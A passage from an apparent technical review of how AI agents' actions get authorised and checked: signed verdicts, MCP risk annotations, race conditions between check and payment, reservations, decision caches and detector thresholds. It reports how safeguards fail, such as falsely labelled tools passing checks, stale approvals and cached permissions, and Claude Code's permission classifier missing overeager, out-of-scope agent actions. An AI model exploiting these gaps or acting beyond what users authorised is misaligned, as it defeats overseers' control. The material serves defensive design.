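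More elaborate cryptography has a similar limit. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a request satisfies a policy without revealing private facts. The team could prove to a bank that a payment was within the team's limit without disclosing how much it had spent. But if the ledger omitted the last payment, the team could produce a valid proof from the wrong total.

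A signature can at least tie a detector's score to the action it was computed for. Shajari proposes that an assessment include a digest of the action, so that nobody can take a low score from a harmless payment and attach it to another. The prototype doesn't implement this.

### Approvals that exist only as text

A chat message that reads "Maria has approved this" may come from a colleague, the agent's own summary or someone pretending to be Maria. Like an approval written on an invoice, it doesn't prove she approved anything unless the software can trace it to something she did herself.

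The usual solution is to ask Maria to confirm the payment outside the agent's conversation. The decision point sends the canonical payment to a page she has logged in to, and records her answer with her identity, the digest of the payment and how many payments she is allowing. Xu and colleagues require this kind of confirmation, tied to the action on the screen. A "yes" in the chat is weaker, even if Maria typed it, because the agent may have asked about several payments.

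Chat can still carry approvals if the software authenticates each message and links the answer to one request. *aiAuthZ* attaches a cryptographic code to each incoming message to identify the human sender. The code blocked impersonation attempts that checking the action alone had missed. It would not help if someone had stolen Maria's account.

Even a genuine approval should not override every other rule. In Fatmi's design, when a person approves an action, the software adds the approval to the facts about the situation and evaluates the action again before deciding whether to release it. If Maria approves a payment of 4 credits but another agent has meanwhile spent the rest of the day's allowance, the software blocks the payment.

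### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

The software also needs to know which calls require a check or an approval at all, and it may get this information from the tool's supplier. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the program that offers a tool is a *server*, and the software that uses it for the agent is a *client*. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four risk labels, called annotations, to each tool:

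| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties | True |

Because the default annotations describe the worst case, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as risky. The specification also tells clients to distrust all annotations unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's Java library documentation, *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

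During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the Model Context Protocol's creators, asked how a client can use a label that it can't trust. A server can set readOnlyHint to true and delete the user's files anyway. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol's maintainers describe the final design as a compromise in which every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it.

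The maintainers argue that labels give clients and servers a shared vocabulary for risk. A company that runs its own servers can use one rule, such as "ask before any destructive action", instead of writing a rule for every tool. Labels can also help clients notice dangerous combinations of tools. For example, a tool that searches email is much more dangerous in a session that also has a tool for sending data to strangers, and openWorldHint could help a client detect this. But the maintainers report that many servers supply no labels and that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A user who installs a dishonest server may therefore get no benefit from the warning in the specification.

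A safe rule is that a label from an untrusted server may add caution but never remove it. If c is the level of caution the client would choose by itself and ℓ is the level the label suggests, the client uses max(c, ℓ). An unknown payment tool with readOnlyHint set to true still needs approval, and a tool that seemed harmless needs approval if its server labels it destructive. At worst, a false label then causes unnecessary approval requests. This rule is slightly more permissive than a strict reading of the Java documentation, which would not let the label add caution either. The rule also matters for idempotentHint, because a client that believed a hint wrongly set to true might repeat a payment after a lost reply.

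Signing the labels prevents others from changing them on the way without being detected. Xu and colleagues altered the labels of 27 high-risk tools to make them look safer. Software that accepted unsigned labels let all 27 through, but with authenticated descriptions it rejected them all. A dishonest server can still sign a false label, so the client has to decide whose signatures to trust.

The protocol's maintainers advise that if safety depends on a label being true, the guarantee should come from an enforcement mechanism, such as an authorisation check or a sandbox. The paying agent needs so few tools that the team can label them itself, in settings that neither the agent nor the tools' suppliers can edit.

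## Keeping a verdict valid until the action takes effect

A signed verdict can be genuine, correct and attached to the right payment, but still be out of date by the time the payment goes through if someone else has since spent the rest of the day's allowance.

### From operating systems to agents

Operating systems had this time-of-check to time-of-use problem long before AI agents existed. In the classic case, a privileged program writes to a file for an ordinary user. It checks that the user may write to the file, then opens the file by name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program now overwrites the passwords.

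*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) lists the usual defences. A program can check and use a file in one *atomic* operation, which nothing else can interrupt. It can also lock the file while it works, or run with fewer privileges so that a successful attack does less damage.

In an agent, the gap lies between two tool calls, while the model reads the first result and decides what to do next. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, then try to book it after someone else has taken it. In a simulated Slack workspace, Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.7 seconds, long enough for another program to change something.

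They took 66 tasks with at least two tool calls from AgentDojo, the benchmark that the FORGE researchers also used. In 56 of these, a later call depended on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They tried three defences on an agent using GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced.
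- Fusing two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to think between the calls, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The starting figure is surprisingly low for an agent whose plans were vulnerable in 55 of 66 tasks. But 14% of 55 and 12% of 66 both come to about 8 tasks, so the figure may count only the flaws that the monitor could detect. If so, the defences reduced the number of flawed tasks from about 8 to about 5. A gap of 0.07 seconds also remains. The study is more useful as early evidence that ordinary office tasks often contain this flaw, and that asking a model to avoid it achieves little.

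### Two payments and one remaining credit

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, reduce the problem to a small example. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two of its agents, A and B, each want to pay 1 credit, and they use different accounts. The outcome depends on the order of events:

| Step | One after the other | At the same time | Delayed by human review |
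|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check A: 9 + 1 = 10, allow | Check A: 9 + 1 = 10, allow | Check A: ask a person |
| 2 | Pay A: the total is 10 | Check B: 9 + 1 = 10, allow | Check B: 9 + 1 = 10, allow |
| 3 | Check B: 10 + 1 = 11, deny | Pay A: the total is 10 | Pay B: the total is 10 |
| 4 | No payment | Pay B: the total is 11 | The person approves A, and paying it would bring the total to 11 |

In the middle column, each check is correct for the total it read, but together they let the team overspend. Peng and Wu call this *stale authorisation*, meaning the system acts on an allow verdict after the facts that justified it have changed. The right-hand column shows the slower version, a *stale approval*, where the gap lasts as long as the person takes to answer, whether that is an hour or a weekend.

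Payments A and B conflict because each changes the total that the other's check relied on. A system that only looks for two operations writing to the same account won't detect this conflict, because A and B take money from different accounts.

### Policy-state serialisability

Running every check and payment one at a time would prevent the problem, but it would be slow. Peng and Wu therefore require a weaker property, *policy-state serialisability*. The *policy state* is all the changing facts that the rules use, such as the day's total. Operations may overlap if running them one at a time in some order would give the same verdicts, effects and final state. In that order, each verdict must be correct for the state immediately before it. If one operation finished before another began, it must also come first in the order.

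For the operation in position i, write rᵢ for the request and Sᵢ for the policy state just before it. Q picks out the facts that the rules need, P is the rules, and E is the effect of the action on the policy state. The verdict dᵢ and the next state must then satisfy:

- dᵢ = P(rᵢ, Q(Sᵢ, rᵢ))
- Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Sᵢ, rᵢ) if dᵢ is allow
- Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ is deny

The middle column of the table fails this test. If A goes first, then S₁ = 9 and A's payment raises the total to S₂ = 10. B should then be denied under the rules, but the system allowed it. If B goes first, A should be denied, but the system allowed that too, so neither order explains what happened. The left-hand column passes because it is already such an order.

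The definition covers only operations that have ended in allow or deny, so it doesn't guarantee that a payment waiting for approval will ever go through.

### How MasuGate joins the check to the payment

MasuGate, Peng and Wu's prototype, meets this requirement by keeping the check and the payment together:

1. The owner of the ledger declares in advance which facts each input to a rule reads and which facts each kind of payment changes. Each group of facts has a name, such as "team-budget:research".
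2. When a request arrives, MasuGate works out all the names that the check and the payment involve, and locks them.
3. It reads the total and evaluates the rules. If they allow the payment, it makes the payment and updates the total in one database *transaction*, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all.
4. It releases the locks.

Requests that share no names can run in parallel. The agent receives the result of the payment, not an allow verdict that it could keep and use later.

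Peng and Wu prove that this procedure gives policy-state serialisability if the declarations are complete, meaning that the locked names cover everything the rules read and everything the effect reads or writes. Locking an unnecessary name only slows things down, but missing a necessary one can let a stale authorisation through. The proof also assumes that every change to the policy state goes through MasuGate, so the guarantee no longer holds if an administrator corrects the ledger by hand during a check. Complete mediation must therefore cover the facts behind a verdict as well as the actions it governs.

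### What the tests found

In the main test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. With no coordination, the software made about 79 transfers on average. It made about 81 when the caller read the total and passed it to Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses. Cedar's answers were correct for the totals it received, but some of those totals were already out of date. MasuGate, a single global lock and a hand-written transaction each allowed exactly 50.

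A second test simulated purchasing. Each of 256 workflows had to respect a daily cost limit for its agent, a team budget and the available stock, and some also needed a person's approval. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another system for applying policies to agents. These are averages over five runs:

| System | Purchases made | Purchases still valid when made |
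|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its built-in cost guard checks the limit and records the charge in one step. But it exceeded a team budget and oversold an item in every run. The checks on those totals, which were kept outside the toolkit, ran before the delay for simulated reasoning or approval, and the database changed after it.

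All of these workloads were scripted, without a language model. This doesn't weaken the main finding, since two payments can collide whatever produced them. But the tests don't show how a real agent would respond to a refusal, for instance whether it would split a payment in two. Peng and Wu also concentrated much of the traffic on a few busy teams and items, so the error rates would be lower where agents rarely compete. Users of Microsoft's toolkit could also connect it to their database more carefully than Peng and Wu did.

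### What coordination costs

The simplest remedy is one global lock, which makes every payment wait until the previous check and payment have finished. It is easy to implement correctly, and it is fast when payments are quick. In a test with 16 separate budgets and almost instant transfers, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers a second, about 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second and the global lock 52.7, because the lock made teams with separate budgets wait for each other.

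A programmer can also write the rule directly into the transaction that makes the payment. This was as safe as MasuGate and slightly faster with the longer transfers, but every change to the rule then requires changing the code that moves money. Peng and Wu made five typical changes to a sample policy, such as adding a limit for each agent. They had to change 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy in MasuGate. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence about programming effort. The hand-written transaction is probably better for a team with one stable limit and one database. A system like MasuGate becomes worthwhile when many rules share the same facts and change often.

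### While a person decides

Human review makes the choice harder, because a reviewer may be away and a database transaction should not stay open until they return. There are three main ways to handle the wait.

*Rechecking*, as in Fatmi's design, means evaluating the rules again after the person answers. In the right-hand column of the first table, the recheck would refuse payment A. The team stays within its limit, but the person's approval has no effect. Payment B went through first only because nobody had to review it. If large payments need approval and small ones don't, a stream of small payments can keep blocking a large one that a manager has already approved.

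A *hold* keeps the whole budget locked until the person answers. Payment B waits, and the system then checks it against the new total. This protects the approval, but every other payment from the same budget waits too, even if there is plenty of money left.

A *reservation* sets aside only the amount under review. If s is the amount spent, r the amount reserved, a the new payment and L the limit, the system allows the new payment only if s + r + a ≤ L. Suppose the limit is 10 credits. With 5 spent and 1 reserved, other agents can still spend 4. With 9 spent and 1 reserved, the system refuses payment B immediately, since 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. If the person rejects payment A, the reserved credit becomes available again, but B's agent may have given up by then.

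Peng and Wu tested these with one transfer waiting about a second for approval, 16 transfers from unrelated budgets, and one rival transfer from the same budget:

| Method | Unrelated transfers | Rival transfer | The approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held throughout | All wait | Waits | Goes through |
| Recheck | All go through | Goes through first | The recheck refuses it |
| Hold on one budget | All go through | Waits, then the system refuses it | Goes through |
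| Reservation | All go through | The system refuses it at once | Goes through |

In a larger test, a rival always arrived during the wait by design, so rechecking invalidated every pending approval, while holds and reservations preserved them all. However, holds and reservations slowed the prototype under heavy load. With 64 teams, 7.5% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second approval window under holds and 12.4% under reservations, compared with 18.0% under rechecking.

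Reservations suit anything that can be counted, such as money, stock or seats. They are also useful when an agent delegates. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is permitted to buy one item. It asks two other agents to buy the item and gives each an allowance of one. Both stay within their allowance, but together they buy two items. A shared reservation prevents this if the system checks the remaining quantity and reserves the item in a single step.

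A reservation can't keep every kind of fact from changing. If a supplier's account turns out to be fraudulent while Maria is considering a payment to it, the system should recheck and refuse the payment, even if she approves it. It makes sense for the system to reserve the money when it sends her the request and to recheck everything else after she answers.

### An approval for an older version

A verdict can also depend on facts that involve no quantity to reserve. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with two sessions open on the same project. The first session requested permission to write to a file. While that request was pending, the second session got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. When the first approval came through, the software confirmed who was asking, which file and operation the approval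 covered, and that nobody had revoked it, and then overwrote the newer version.

The software checked whether the approval had been revoked but never compared the file's current version with the version for which the session had requested approval. An approval can become outdated without anyone revoking it. Zhang and colleagues point out that software can therefore pass every test involving revoked approvals and still fail every test involving changed files.

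Their remedy attaches the file's version number to the approval and writes only if the number still matches. This blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in a controlled test. The comparison and the write must be one atomic step, because another session could otherwise save the file between them. Many databases and storage services offer this as a *conditional write*, for example "save this if the current version is still 7". It needs no lock during the wait and rejects only requests that arrive after the file has changed.

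For a payment to the printer, the version number could belong to the printer's entry in the supplier list. If the bookkeeper changes the account number during the review, the payment fails and the agent has to ask again. The payment would also fail if the bookkeeper only corrected a telephone number. The software could avoid this unnecessary failure by comparing only the fields that the check used.

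### Revoked permissions and changed rules

Both the facts and the rules can change during the wait. Shajari cites an example from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. A purchasing agent gets authorisation for a workflow, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the workflow continues under the old authorisation.

The expiry time in a signed record limits how long this can go on, and the enforcement point can check it without contacting anyone. But a verdict that is valid for five minutes can be wrong for nearly five minutes, and two conflicting payments made within a second of each other will both fall within that time. A shorter lifetime means more requests to the decision point and more verdicts that expire before the agent can use them.

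Checking the policy version catches edits to the rules immediately, as long as the enforcement point has the latest version number. Shajari's *authority epoch*, the version number in the simulated trading test, covers the case where the rules stay the same but the agent's authority under them shrinks. If new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit while an order is queued, the epoch changes but the policy version doesn't, and the enforcement point refuses the order.

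Sometimes the change affects just one action and leaves the agent's general authority alone. Shajari proposes an additional version number for this, so the complete check on a payment has four parts:

| What to establish | Mechanism | Change it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The rules permit this payment | The decision point | The payment exceeds the limit |
| The agent's authority is the same as when it got the verdict | Authority epoch | The agent's limit has fallen from 10 to 8 |
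| The other conditions behind the verdict still hold | Version number for those conditions | Maria has withdrawn her approval of this payment |
| Nothing can change between these comparisons and the payment | Transaction or conditional write | Another payment arrives just after the comparison |

The last row matters because a version check has its own time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the enforcement point confirms the epoch half a second before it submits the order, the epoch can change in between. Shajari accepts that version numbers can identify a stale authorisation but can't by themselves stop it from taking effect.

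The effect of a revocation depends on how far the action has got. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access to a data source stops future reads but doesn't remove what the agent has already copied. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't cancel a request that has already reached an outside service, and nobody can revoke information that a recipient already has.

### Rereading the policy

Reading the current policy just before acting may not be enough. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling*, using teams of language-model agents whose permissions changed during a task. They counted the prohibited actions that went through and checked whether the agents completed the actions that the new policy allowed. A system that refuses everything would block every prohibited action but fail to complete the allowed ones.

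| Method | Prohibited actions carried out | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the policy read earlier | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the policy again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then check the version before acting | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The experiment shows that an old policy can do harm both by permitting what is now forbidden and by blocking what is now allowed. The first row doesn't estimate how often agents act on old rules, because the experiment changed the policy on purpose.

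Rereading removed nearly all the errors. The version check stopped the last one, but it also blocked 37 legitimate actions. The check accepts a proposal only if it is correctly tied to the current policy and to the chain of messages behind it, and only 170 of the 240 proposals were. A team that moves money might accept those lost actions, but it would do better to have ordinary software record the policy version and the chain of messages, so that a model's mistake in recording them doesn't block a legitimate payment.

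Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens after a refusal. They told agents what was wrong with a stale proposal and gave them one chance to correct it. None of the corrected proposals passed, and the agents completed none of the 120 authorised actions. Other agents wrote a new proposal from the updated policy instead, and they completed all 120. After refusing a stale payment, the software should therefore discard the old call, reread the ledger and the rules, and have the agent write a new proposal.

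### Reusing an earlier decision

A decision cache deliberately relies on old verdicts by storing the result of a check and reusing it when the same request comes back. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this practice in 1975, but a slow detector may be unusable without it.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) shows how much caching can save. The system intercepts a coding agent's system calls, as Tether does, and uses a language model to judge whether each one is necessary and safe. A typical task produces about 28,000 decisions. Asking the model every time would take over 25 hours and cost about $13. Sixty fixed rules settle 97% of the decisions, such as whether to allow a read of a shared library, and the cache settles nearly all the rest. That leaves the model 7.8 calls to judge per task, which takes about 25 seconds. With the rules alone, it would have to judge around 930 calls, which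 would take about 50 minutes.

AgentBouncer reduced successful attacks from 99.4% to 10.6% of 340 attempts, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did unsupervised.

The cache has two parts with different risks. The *exact cache* reuses a decision when the same operation on the same file or address comes up again, so the decision may be out of date. If the model allows the agent to run a script and an attacker then rewrites it, AgentBouncer will allow the new version to run because the file name hasn't changed. Joos and Pradel note that the script would still need further system calls to do any damage, and AgentBouncer checks those too. Storing a digest of the script's contents with the decision would remove more of the risk, since any edit would trigger a new check.

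The *promotion cache* lets the model extend an allow decision to a whole folder, which may be too broad. In one test, the model allowed a harmless command to read a file listing the computer's processors, and extended the permission to all of `/sys`, a large area of system information. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without any check. The cache accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks. The kernel setting was hardly a secret, but the same mistake in a folder of passwords would be serious.

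AgentBouncer empties its cache after each task, because a permission that makes sense for installing software may not for editing a document. It also gives stored denials priority over promoted permissions.

A payment check can cache some results but not others. It can keep a detector's score for an invoice as long as the invoice and the detector stay the same, and it can keep the printer's place on the supplier list until someone edits the list. It should never cache whether a payment is within the daily limit, because each payment changes the day's total. The detector is usually the slow part of the check, and recalculating the total takes almost no time.

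### Services that can't join the transaction

MasuGate's guarantee depends on the payment and the total being in the same database. A real bank won't let a customer's software include a transfer in its own transaction. Even if it did, the software would have to keep its locks while it waited for a reply over the internet. Peng and Wu leave this problem to future work but outline a procedure, which for a payment of 1 credit would look like this:

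1. In one atomic step, check that s + r + a ≤ L and reserve the credit.
2. Save a permanent record of the intended payment, with an identifier and the authorisation behind it.
3. Send the payment to the bank with the identifier.
4. If the bank confirms the payment, count the credit as spent. If the bank confirms that it made no payment, release the credit.
5. If no answer comes, keep the credit reserved and find out what happened.

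The last step is the difficult one. Zhou and Zhang observe that releasing the credit after a timeout could let the team overspend, because the payment may have gone through, while keeping it reserved indefinitely could block useful work. How well a team can resolve this depends on what the service offers:

- If it can cancel a pending request, the team may be able to stop the payment.
- If it recognises repeated identifiers, the agent can safely try again, as in CapLease.
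- If it can report the status of a request, the team can find out whether to release the credit.

These features don't replace each other, because a bank might prevent a duplicate payment without confirming that the original went through. If the bank offers none of them, a person may have to read the bank statement before anyone can use the reserved credit.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may come up with a new plan after a timeout, for instance by splitting the payment or using a different tool. A conventional program would repeat the failed request exactly, with the same identifier, but the agent's request looks new to the bank. As long as the original credit stays reserved and every route uses the same ledger, the team still can't exceed its daily limit, but it can pay the printer twice within that limit. To prevent this, the ledger has to link each payment to the invoice it settles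 and refuse a second payment for the same invoice while the outcome of the first is unknown.

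## Turning a score into a decision

In the payment example, the detector gives the printer's invoice a score of 0.03, which the decision point treats as low enough to allow the payment. Someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which the decision point stops allowing actions, and a good choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The mechanism itself can be simple. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform in which a model judges some content by answering "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes an internal score for each word, z_safe and z_unsafe, and the software converts the two into a number between 0 and 1:

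- p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The platform treats the content as unsafe if p ≥ τ. Whoever deploys the platform can set the threshold τ.

### The cost of each error

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless action, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. If correct decisions cost nothing, then on average:

- Blocking the action costs (1 − p) × C_block.
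- Allowing it costs p × C_miss.

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block, which rearranges to:

- p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a wrongly blocked command from a coding agent wastes 5 credits' worth of an engineer's time, and the damage from a harmful command costs 5,000 credits to repair. The threshold is then 5 / 5,005, or about 0.001, so the check should block any command with more than about a one in a thousand chance of doing harm. It should block a command with a score of 0.03, because allowing it would cost 150 credits on average and blocking it would cost less than 5.

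For the paying agent, a fraudulent payment loses 4 credits. If paying the printer late costs 1 credit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the score of 0.03 is acceptable. Without the bank's daily cap, an attacker who got past the detector could take far more than 4 credits, and the team would need a much lower threshold.

By this rule, a threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Yet it is the usual setting for models that screen text, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of such models on South-East Asian languages. Two of the three models in its threshold test had their highest F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, at around 0.1. F1 also doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is, so 0.1 isn't a universal threshold either.

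A detector's vendor usually doesn't know what a late payment or a deleted database would cost a particular customer. Stripe, a payments company, deals with this in two ways. It gives businesses that issue cards a fraud score for each purchase, and advises them to test possible thresholds on their own past data and choose one that suits their tolerance for risk. For merchants that accept cards, Stripe's *Radar risk settings* says that Stripe manages the threshold and the merchant picks a goal such as "maximize protection" or "maximize revenue". That choice gives Stripe a rough idea of what blocked legitimate purchases and missed fraud would cost the merchant, which a vendor that sets one threshold for everybody has to guess.

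### Whether the score is a probability

The rule works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 3 in 100 actions scored 0.03 are harmful. A detector can rank actions by risk very well and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the most accurate models it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates.

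Reasoning can make the problem worse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that reasons before answering with one that only gives a label. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, leaving few scores in between for a threshold to separate. When it was limited to flagging 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to find harmful content. The label-only model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple correction reduced this to 1.5. That is still fifteen times the coding team's threshold of 0.001. An average over all scores is also a poor guide to the error at very low scores, where this team makes its decisions. To check those scores directly, the team would need about 10,000 labelled actions with scores near 0.001 to find 10 harmful ones.

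Calibration also depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose the developers calibrated a detector on a test set in which half the actions were harmful, but only 1 in 200 actions in the team's own traffic is harmful. If harmful actions look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones, the team can correct a score by multiplying its odds, p / (1 − p), by 1/199. A score of 0.03 then becomes a probability of about 0.00016. This is below the threshold of 0.001, so the check should allow a command that it would have blocked on the raw score.

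The meaning of a score also matters. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores calibrated to reflect how likely content is to match a category such as violence. A news report can match that category without harming anyone. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* describes a filter that returns one of four grades, from safe to high. These grades aren't probabilities, so a customer who wants to use the cost rule first has to measure how often content with each grade is harmful.

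A team without calibrated scores can still control how often it blocks legitimate replies. For one detector, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) took 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so that at most three (1.6%) would raise an alert. This method needs no harmful examples and works with any score that tends to rank harmful replies above legitimate ones. But it doesn't account for the harm a missed reply could do, so the team still has to measure how many harmful replies get through.

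### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode uses two stages with different levels of caution. A fast filter gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would block an action, the classifier considers the same input again and reasons before it decides. The slower stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces wrong blocks and can only add to the misses. In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

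| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and missed data thefts on 1,000 generated attempts. It calls the 17% miss rate for overeager actions "the honest number". The miss rates for those actions are rough, because the sample had only 52 of them.

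To see what the percentages mean in practice, assume that 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and use the coding team's costs of 5 and 5,000:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 846 | About 3 | About 20,700 |
| Both stages | About 40 | 8 or 9 | About 42,700 |

With the two errors weighted this way, the team would do better without the slower stage. That stage prevents about 806 wrong blocks but lets through about 5 more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 155 times as bad as a wrong block. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of dangerous actions. With 5 in 10,000 instead of 50, the break-even ratio would be over 1,500, and using both stages would be better.

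A wrong block in auto mode usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. But Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With the fast filter alone, there would be twenty wrong blocks after about 235 harmless actions, so a long unattended task would be impossible. The harm from one wrong block therefore depends on how many others there are, and a single value for C_block doesn't account for this.

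### Danger and consent

A lower threshold for danger would not have prevented most of the misses that Anthropic examined, because the classifier had correctly classed those actions as dangerous but wrongly classed them as approved by the user. For instance, it could wrongly count approval of an earlier, similar action, such as a deletion, as approval of the current one.

The cost rule shows how strong the evidence of consent should be. Suppose a command is certain to destroy work worth 5,000 credits, and this counts as harm only if the user didn't consent. The probability of harm is the probability that the user didn't consent, so the check should allow the command only if the probability of consent is at least 99.9%. A vague request to tidy up is much weaker evidence than this threshold requires.

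Often the user hasn't said enough for any classifier to be sure. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests written to leave the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. Some of these were edits to project files, which the classifier didn't review, but it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to their harder workload.

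*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same requests. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule stated in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without telling it to leave other people's files alone.

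The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%. Wrong blocks also fell, in Claude Code's case from 42% to 2%. Moving a threshold, by contrast, reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answers, but real users would leave things out.

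A checker can correctly judge that a user hasn't authorised an action and still approve it. Codex's checker rates both the user's authorisation and the risk. In one run with the added sentences, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible. If the policy is that agents may do only what users have authorised, low risk shouldn't make up for missing authorisation, and the decision point should treat the two as separate conditions.

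### When the detector changes

A threshold is set for one version of one detector. Suppose the detector's owner releases an update that halves every score, and nobody tells the team that set the threshold at 0.001. The check now allows everything that the old version scored between 0.001 and 0.002. The messages have the same format, the signatures are valid, and no component reports an error.

Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is, has changed the scores it gives to the same text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service to rescore a large set of texts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of texts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The service's maintainers had warned that scores could change without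 an announcement. A website that hid comments scoring above 0.5 could have hidden far fewer after the updates without changing its policy.

Switching to a better model can also make an old threshold unsuitable. Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but kept the old thresholds. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134, a problem that a team tracking only misses would not have seen. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

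OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model, and that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The guide's examples request the model as "omni-moderation-latest", so OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still describes the September 2024 version, so upgrades have apparently been rare. Its accuracy figures also date from then and don't cover newer data.

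The team that owns the threshold can protect itself with a few habits:

1. Request a dated version of the detector where the vendor offers one, and log the version with every score.
2. Keep a fixed set of labelled actions, including some near the threshold, and score them again after every update. If the vendor doesn't announce updates, do this on a schedule. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for research benchmarks.
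3. If the scores have moved, work out the threshold again from the new scores and the current costs.
4. Try the new threshold on real traffic before enforcing it. AWS offers a "detect mode" for its Bedrock guardrails that previews their results.

Sometimes a scoring service shuts down, leaving no new version to recalibrate. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026 and that customers who need to move won't get direct help. A replacement's scores won't mean the same thing, so those customers will have to choose new thresholds.

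### People as decision-makers

The obvious way to handle a doubtful score is to ask a person. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well this works. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

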